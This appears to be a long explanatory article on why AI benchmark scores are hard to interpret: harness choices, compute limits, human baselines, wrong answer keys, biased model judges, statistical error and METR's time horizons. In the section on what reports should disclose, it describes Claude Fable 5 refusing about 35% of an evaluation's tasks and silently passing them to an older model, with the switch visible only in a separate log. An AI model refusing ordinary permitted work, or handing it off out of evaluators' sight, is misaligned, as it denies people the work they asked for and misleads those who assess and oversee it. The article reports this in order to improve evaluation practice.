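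GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard harness, is listed in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100%. A plot of that column over time would show a jump that is partly due to a change of software. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, but without knowing which harness was used, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between them and the leaders comes from the models.

### A neutral harness or the best one

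The case for a standard harness is that it holds everything constant except the model. It has no tools or special features, so a model's weaknesses are easier to see, and no company gets an advantage from better software. A company that supplies its own adapter also has an interest in a high score.

OpenAI replies that using the same harness for every model is not neutral. It trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and its products keep them there. A harness that removes these messages tests a model under conditions that OpenAI's customers never have to encounter. Removing them would do less harm to a model whose training depended less on retained reasoning. That could be why Fable overtakes Astra with the standard harness, though Fable might also just take better notes.

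Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A standard harness shows which model does better with the same limited memory, which is useful for comparing this year's model with last year's. Employers and safety regulators need to know what people can get a system to do, and the best available harness shows that. Claims about AGI are usually about this too. If a system plays a game badly only because its notes were deleted, the low score is poor evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

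The help a harness gives must have some limit, however, or the harness could contain the solutions. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC's games, and OpenAI uses them for ordinary work. But when engineers tune a harness on these games, its score partly reflects what the engineers learned. A reasonable rule would be to accept any harness that its makers use unchanged on unrelated tasks.

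Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but is acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize published both scores for Astra, which is better than choosing between them.

### Computers, time and money

The machines that run a test can also change the result. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, while varying the memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest, a difference larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could end a task even if the model had made no mistake. Generous limits also let the agent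 try methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages.

Competitions deal with this by giving everyone the same computer. Frieder had one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet for ARC-AGI-3. His agents tested their ideas with short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a freely available model. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Both scores exceed Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness. They are evidence of what careful engineering can achieve with limited hardware and time, but they don't establish which model is better, because the entrants built their systems for this benchmark and played a different set of games.

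Tests of commercial models often have no fixed budget. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* say that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. But every Astra run in the table above cost more, and ARC Prize's announcement shows Astra on the leaderboard, so the limit apparently no longer applies to the games. The notes also say that if a model does not finish the test, the remaining tasks count as wrong. This is sensible for a ranking, but a low score could then mean either that the model failed the tasks or that it never reached them.

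A total cost is more useful when divided by the number of tasks. If $18,800 covers one attempt at each of the 55 semi-private games, Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $30 an attempt in fees and bonuses. On that assumption, people cost less than a tenth as much as Astra, even though Astra used fewer moves.

The gap could close quickly, because much of the cost depends on software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that keeps a game's history in a log outside the conversation and retrieves only the relevant parts. In the research behind it, two specialised harnesses with similar scores used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens as this one.

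### A fair human baseline

Human scores also depend on test conditions. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of its games, but this only required two testers to solve each game. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%. A model that scores 50% is therefore half as good as people by the first figure, but slightly better than the average tester by the second. The people tested should also match the claim. A claim that a model is "as good as most adults" requires a representative sample of adults, whereas these testers had accepted an invitation to a centre in San Francisco. Similarly, a claim that a model can replace accountants requires a comparison with accountants.

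The testers and the model should also have had the same amount of practice. The testers were seeing the games for the first time, so they are a fair comparison for a model on hidden games, but not on public ones that may have been in its training data.

Tools are harder to equalise between people and models. A person remembers why they made their last move, but a model loses that information unless the harness retains its reasoning. A model with Python can build a copy of the game and search it for a solution, which the human testers presumably could not do. People also see each screen as a picture, while the models in OpenAI's test received it as text. No harness removes all these differences, but one that retains reasoning and does not let the model run code seems closest to the testers' situation.

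The testers had limited time and earned a bonus for each finished game, so they had a reason to hurry but no reason to save actions. Because the scoring rule compares the number of actions, the human baseline may be worse than what the same people could do if they tried to use fewer. This could exaggerate the finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize could check by paying a new group of testers for every action they saved.

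### What a report should disclose

The model named in a result may not have done every task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and handed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the response, so an evaluator who read only the responses would have missed it. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models twice, once on the tasks it had done alone and once with Opus's work included. Artificial Analysis (2026) handled the same problem by stating next to its results that it had run Fable 5 at maximum effort with Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

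A reader needs the following to interpret a score or repeat the test:

- the exact version of the model, any fallback model, and how often the fallback took over
- the harness and its version, since Rodionov warns that an update to an agent's software can change its results
- what the harness keeps between steps, what it deletes or summarises, and when
- the tools, including code and internet access
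- the reasoning effort, preferably with results at several levels
- the limits on time, actions and spending, and how unfinished tasks count
- the memory and processing power of the machines that ran the tasks
- which items the system faced, whether they were public, and how many attempts it had
- the total cost, the cost per task and the date of the prices
- for human scores, who took part, how they were chosen and paid, what practice and tools they had, and whether the figure describes everyone or only those who succeeded

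## Scoring: answer keys, judges and proofs

An evaluator can score a system's answer, program or report in five main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | a short answer and an answer key | right or wrong | the key is wrong, or a right answer has an unexpected form |
| Automated tests | a program, or files that an agent has changed | pass or fail | the tests demand something the task never mentioned, or miss a fault |
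| Language-model judge | an output, plus a key, a list of criteria or a rival output | a verdict, mark or preference | the judge misses mistakes or rewards irrelevant features |
| Human experts | the same | the same | experts disagree, hurry or don't know the answer |
| Proof checker | a formal statement and a formal proof | accepted or rejected | the statement doesn't mean what people think it means |

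Many tests combine these methods. In Artificial Analysis's index, at least 30% of the weight comes from tests graded partly or entirely by a language model.

### Wrong answers in the key

Exact match is the cheapest scoring method to run. A program finds the final answer in the output and compares it with the key. Simple versions mark "0.5" wrong if the key has "1/2", so evaluators now often use a language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. This fixes mismatches in how answers are written, but not errors in the key.

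Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong. A perfect system always gives the right answer, so if it never matches a wrong key, it scores 90%. More generally,

score = a(1 − e) + ge

where e is the share of keys that are wrong, a is the system's accuracy on the other items and g is how often it matches a wrong key. If e is 10%, a score of 95% is possible only if the system matches at least half of the wrong keys. That would suggest that the answers had leaked into its training data, or that it had learned to guess what a question-writer would put, mistakes included. Wrong keys also make systems look more alike. If neither of two systems ever matches a wrong key, a real gap of 10 points between them shrinks to 9.

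Humanity's Last Exam shows how large e can be. It has 2,500 very difficult academic questions, all multiple-choice or short-answer. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's makers, who include the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe each answer as unambiguous and easy to verify. According to Scale AI, they also removed questions that people had reported as faulty before finalizing the set in April 2025.

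The research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading, judging by the published literature. One reason, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, was that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. The exam's makers then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The experts may be wrong in some cases, but if all the disputed answers were faulty, a perfect system would score between about 71% and 82% on such questions.

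A team at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the questions it didn't approve may also have had correct keys. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and the uncertain group includes questions from fields such as the humanities, where the team didn't attempt repairs because it had no reliable way to check them.

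One of the faulty questions concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target would accept the proposals if both were the same model. The answer key gave less than 100% of the time, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, as the theory implies. The original answer might well be true of a real computer, so the question was arguably ambiguous rather than wrong.

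The team then tested several models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
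| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that the team changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text questions. The models stayed in the same order, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The errors therefore cast more doubt on how much the models knew than on which was best.

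The revision may have helped the models too much. GPT-5.2 did better on the changed questions than on the revised exam as a whole, which is odd if the changes only removed errors. Zhai and colleagues used several leading models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the models' suggestions could have influenced them. The gap could also exist because the rest of the exam still contains wrong keys, especially among the 689 uncertain questions.

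The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but only 58% and 50% on knowledge. Even if 10% of the keys were still wrong, they would account for less than a third of the questions that Opus 5.5 missed, though that share would grow as models' scores approached 90%.

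### Tests that reject correct code

Automated tests suit tasks with many right answers, because they check what a program does instead of how it is written. In SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the developers fixed the bug. The model's change must pass two sets of tests that it never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the developers' fix, so it shows whether the model has broken something else.

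OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 because some of these tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and the company kept 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set and urged other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked any problem they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, had serious flaws:

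- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One real fix had dealt with three bugs in a mathematical function. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
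- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score higher than 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that models had reached.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost unsolvable. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which was not explicitly specified in the task. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with this name. The model had evidently learned about that version in training.

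OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models to find out what they remembered of the tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 recalled a condition that the real fix had added, so it had probably seen the fix. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker, because it quoted a comment that the real fix had deleted, which it could have learned from the old code alone. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so nobody can correct the scores for this.

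The company now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also recommends privately written tasks graded by humans, as in GDPval, despite the cost. Human reviewers can miss problems too, as three engineers had approved each of the flawed tasks in 2024.

The audit looked for tests that reject good code, but tests can also accept bad code, as METR's study of maintainers showed. These errors partly cancel out in the total, so a plausible score is no evidence that the tests are accurate. FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 coding tasks, addresses both problems by adding a language-model judge to the tests and grading changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Opus 5.5 led in October with 46%, according to Artificial Analysis.

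Correcting a scoring program can raise scores even when the models stay the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted an improved scoring program for a banking customer-service test. The old one had mis-scored some agents that ran into a problem and recovered. Scores rose slightly across the tests whose grading had improved, but the rankings hardly changed.

### When a language model is the judge

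Comparing a short answer with a key is the easiest task for a language-model judge. Marking a long answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, is harder. HealthBench, for example, contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A judge can also choose the better of two answers.

Many such choices can be combined into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A system rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The ratings only compare systems with each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led a test of long office tasks in October with a rating of 1,812, but that rating alone doesn't show whether an employer would have accepted any of its work.

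Language-model judges have three well-known biases, each of which needs a different test. Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first, or sometimes last. An evaluator can detect it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge's choice changes with the order in 20 pairs out of 100, its verdicts on those 20 are no evidence of quality, and the evaluator can count them as ties.

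Length bias is a judge's preference for longer answers, perhaps because they look more thorough. To test for it, an evaluator can pad a good answer with sentences that add nothing and see whether its mark goes up. Telling the judge to ignore length may help, but the evaluator should repeat the test to find out.

Judges may also favor their own answers, or those of closely related models. This bias is harder to detect, because a judge that picks its own answers 60% of the time may have written better ones. The evaluator needs an outside standard, such as pairs of answers that human experts consider equally good. If the judge still picks its own answer in much more than half of those pairs, it is probably biased.

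Using several judges from different companies reduces the influence of any one model's preference for its own answers, but it does little about biases the judges share, which may include a preference for longer answers. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a legal test in which three judges grade every document one criterion at a time. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication.

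Rubrics that require an answer to meet every criterion magnify a judge's mistakes. If a task has 20 criteria and the judge is right about each one 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, a perfect answer will pass only 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of the time. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, uses this all-or-nothing rule, and the best score in October was 33%. Some of the failures could be the judge's mistakes, but we can't tell how many from the score alone.

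To check a judge, evaluators have experts grade a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should also measure how often the experts agree with each other, since a judge is unlikely to agree with them more often than that. Overall agreement can be misleading, because if 90% of the answers are wrong, a judge that marks every answer wrong agrees with the experts 90% of the time. It is better to report separately how often the judge passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

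With these two rates, an evaluator can correct the score:

true score = (observed score − bad answers passed) ÷ (good answers passed − bad answers passed)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. A system that is right 60% of the time will appear to score 61%, and one that is right 20% of the time will appear to score 27%. The formula recovers both true scores, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system. If a new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, the judge will pass more of them and the correction will be too small. Evaluators therefore need a new sample of expert grades for each important new model.

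### When the system knows more than its examiners

Expert grades are the standard for checking both answer keys and judges, but they become less useful as systems improve. Feng and colleagues call this difficulty "super-evaluation", and it already arises in some exams. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, experts with PhDs score 65%. If a model that scores much higher disagrees with an expert, the expert's opinion is only weak evidence that the model is wrong.

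When an exam's answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, some correct answers are marked wrong. If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, only about 7% of its answers that are marked wrong are actually correct. If it gets just 2% wrong, that share rises to about 71%. These figures assume that the model's errors are unrelated to those in the key and that two wrong answers never match.

It therefore makes sense to have experts recheck the questions on which strong models disagree with the key, as Zhai and colleagues did. But rechecking only those questions would bias the exam in the models' favour. It would catch errors in the key that lower the models' scores but miss errors that raise them, where the models give the same wrong answer as the key. Evaluators should also recheck a random sample of questions on which the models and the key agree.

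Another solution is to choose problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computing power, but anyone with a computer can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. The examiner doesn't need to know how the system found them. Most mathematical proofs are harder to check, because a single bad step among thousands can invalidate the argument.

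### Proofs that a computer can check

Proofs can be difficult for people to check, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with help from Richard Taylor. The published proof is more than a hundred pages long, and few people can follow all of it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof.

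A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof like this in four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, which leaves no room for ambiguity.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often using commands that tell Lean to fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof until every step applies a basic rule, a definition or a theorem that it has already checked.
4. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them doesn't follow.

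The kernel rejects a bad step however convincing the argument sounds and however brilliant the system that produced it. A valid proof passes whether or not a person could have found it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites another example from 2026, a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has important consequences for prime numbers.

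People still have to check the formal statement, because Lean can establish only that the proof proves what someone wrote. In Lean, Fermat's theorem could have these assumptions and this conclusion:

x, y, z and n are natural numbers; 0 < x; 0 < y; 2 < n; therefore xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0. If the author forgot the condition 0 < x, the statement would be false, since x could be 0 and y could equal z. Lean would then reject every proof, and someone would probably notice the mistake. Writing x < 0 by mistake would be much worse, because no natural number is less than 0. The assumptions could never all be true, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a one-line proof that didn't prove Fermat's theorem.

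Anyone who knows some algebra and a little Lean can check those few conditions. Other theorems are harder to state. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has to correctly define 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. Reviewers must also check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption added as an axiom. Checking the statement and the axioms is still far less work than reading the whole proof.

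A proof checker almost never passes a bad proof of the statement it was given. But a model that finds a correct argument and cannot translate it into Lean gets no credit, so the score partly measures skill with Lean. A proof checker also cannot judge whether a theorem is interesting.

Programmers can use the same approach for software by proving that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. But someone has to write the specification, and SWE-bench's tasks show how easily a description can leave out something the developers cared about.

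For most other work, nobody knows how to write a specification. A legal memo should cite real cases, which a clerk can check. It should also give the client good advice, and that depends on the client's aims, the other side's reaction and how a court will rule. Evaluators can break some of this down into criteria for a judge to score. They can also wait for the outcome of the case, though a client may lose despite excellent advice.

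## Reliability: error, repeatability and measurement range

Even with a flawless answer key, a score depends partly on luck. The system might have scored higher on a different sample of items. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. A human or model grader may also give the same answer different marks each time it is graded. A test is reliable to the degree that its results stay the same despite these sources of variation.

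Evaluators can estimate how much chance affects a score, but few do. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The margin of error

The usual measure is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the average the system would get over endless repetitions with new items. If a system gets a proportion p of n items right, its standard error is

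√(p(1 − p)/n)

A system that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. In 95 cases out of 100, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the system's long-run average, so the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way.

Suppose a rival system scores 83%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The rival is therefore only 1.2 standard errors ahead. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 22% of the time.

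This calculation wastes information if both systems answered the same 500 items. Items that both got right, or both got wrong, have no effect on the gap. Suppose the systems differ on only 35 items, of which the rival wins 25 and loses 10. Its lead is still 15 items, or 3 points, but the standard error of the lead is now

√((35/500 − 0.03²)/500) = 0.01176

or slightly less than 1.2 points. The lead is about 2.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one this large only about 1% of the time. Outsiders can make this paired comparison only if the evaluator publishes the result for every item, because the totals don't show where the systems differ.

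Both calculations treat the items as unrelated, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same document. A system that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. If items are in groups of m, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 3. The 500 items are as informative as 167 unrelated ones, and the margin grows from 3.5 points to 6.1. Evaluators can allow for this by calculating the standard error from the average score of each group.

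Running each item several times can reduce error much less than adding items. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If "mixed" means succeeding half the time, running each task six times instead of once reduces the standard error by only 15%, because most of the random error comes from which tasks the evaluator chose. Using six times as many tasks, run once each, would reduce it by 59%.

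More items and more runs do not reduce an error that pushes every result in the same direction, such as the error from a lenient judge. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites research in which the same answers got different scores when the judge changed. A standard error calculated with either judge would not include this difference.

### Choosing items by difficulty

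A plain percentage counts every item equally, although some items reveal far more than others. If a model has a 99% chance of solving an item, its success tells the evaluator almost nothing new. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, makes this idea exact. In a common version, the probability that a system solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance.

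An item provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about ability, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that the system solves it. Information is greatest when P is one half. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose a is 1 for every item and the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.3. The evaluator needs 45 items if the system solves each one half the time, but 234 if it solves each one 95% of the time.

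In an adaptive test, a program uses this to choose the items:

1. It starts with an item of medium difficulty.
2. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the system's ability.
3. It picks the unused item that provides the most information at that level of ability.
4. It stops when the standard error is small enough.

In the example, well-matched items cut the length of the test by about 80%. An adaptive test would shorten an ordinary benchmark by less, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard items and the adaptive test uses its first few items to find the right level of difficulty.

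Costa agrees that adaptive testing can make AI evaluation cheaper, and reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has combined IRT with a fixed harness and fixed token budgets. But evaluators first have to estimate each item's difficulty from the answers of many other systems. Costa cites simulations in which these estimates became unstable when those systems were few, closely related or unusually distributed. The problem is worse for the hardest items, because only a handful of models can solve them and several may come from the same company.

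The formula also assumes that a single number describes the system. If a model is excellent at mathematics but poor at reading pictures, its maths answers will lead the program to overestimate its performance on pictures. An evaluation of AGI would need a separate estimate for each ability, which would reduce the saving.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of its tries, and each try is independent. It has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k, and the chance of success in all k tries pass^k.

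The right measure depends on the job. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard failed attempts, so one success is enough. A company that uses AI for its payroll needs every run to work.

Evaluators can't calculate pass^k, the chance that a system solves an item on all k attempts, from an average score alone. A system with an independent 90% chance of solving any item on each attempt has a 59% chance of solving a random item five times in a row. A system that always solves 90% of the items and never solves the others has the same average score, but its chance of five successes is 90%. Evaluators have to repeat the items to tell the two systems apart.

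In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues used very easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

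The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% by a lenient standard, which required one success in four for each family of question variants. They averaged 86% by a strict standard, which required consistently correct answers across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% by that standard, and weaker models did far worse. In a group of 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared, all scored at least 98.5% by the lenient standard, but the lowest strict score was 18.6%.

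Faisal's summary that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time" is misleading. Astra failed to be fully consistent on nearly 8% of the families, and full consistency is a much stricter standard than getting one answer right. The questions are also unusually difficult for AI, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The failure rate on a random selection of easy questions would presumably be lower.

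The exam is also partly a test of visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how consistent a model will be for a company that uses it only for text. Small differences between the leaders also mean little, because the strict score counts families. This makes n 136 instead of 544 and gives Astra's 92.4% a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

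### METR's time horizon

METR measures the ability of AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an estimate.
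2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, to predict the chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of a task.

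METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These values imply that β is about 0.8. The curve's predicted success rate for GPT-5 is then 94% on five-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

Many employers would want to know the 99% horizon. Extending GPT-5's curve would put it at about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure one, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

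The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work by itself, as people often assume. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. The 12 hours that Huxiu gave for Astra was probably a time horizon, in which case "work alone for 12 hours" misdescribes it. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people who were new to the task. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the horizon does not describe office work in general.

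METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons have since grown faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, after METR updated its tasks, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. These figures come from The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

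The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that many people fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. But the doubling time changed by no more than 10% under any of the assumptions. This makes sense because multiplying every human time by the same number scales all the horizons equally and doesn't change their growth rate. An error that differs between short and long tasks could change it. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

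The shape of the curve is another source of error. In March METR (2026) reported that its curve depends heavily on how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures on these tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The gap between what a model can do half the time and what it can do 80% of the time may therefore be smaller than METR's figures suggest.

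Multiplying a task's human time by a fixed factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, rather than assuming a fixed relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals does not necessarily mean that ability is improving at a constant rate.

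### When models outgrow the test

IRT shows why a saturated test no longer separates the best systems. Suppose one model's ability is half a unit above another's, and both take 500 items with discrimination *a* = 1. If the weaker model solves half the items, the stronger will solve about 62%, and the gap will be 3.9 standard errors. If the items are so easy that the weaker model solves 95%, the stronger will solve about 97%, and the gap will be only 1.5 standard errors, so the easier test will often miss the same difference in ability.

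A test can also be so hard that it fails to separate systems. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, so the scores were nearly useless for ranking them. A test's useful range lies between too easy and too hard, and fast-improving models can pass through it within months.

METR has had this problem all year. In January METR (2026) expanded its set to about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, but acknowledged that few were too hard for the latest models. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% beyond nearly all the data, and METR can only extrapolate. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent rate.

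In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit to what the model could do. METR concluded only that the results were consistent with the existing trend, and it based that opinion partly on information from Anthropic.

Longer tasks would restore the range, but calibrating them takes a lot of expert time. Timing three experts on each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours would require 12,000 hours, or about six years for one person, even if every attempt succeeded. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess the human times for its longest tasks, so the scale is least certain where it matters most for new models.

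METR warns in the full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but scoring the tasks depends on human judgement, which brings back the disagreements between graders that automatic scoring had avoided.

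### Comparing scores over time

Replacing a saturated test creates a break in the record, because a score on the new version may not mean the same as one on the old. Costa assembled public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to examine how serious such breaks are. He had planned to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but concluded that the measurements could not support a forecast without strong extra assumptions.

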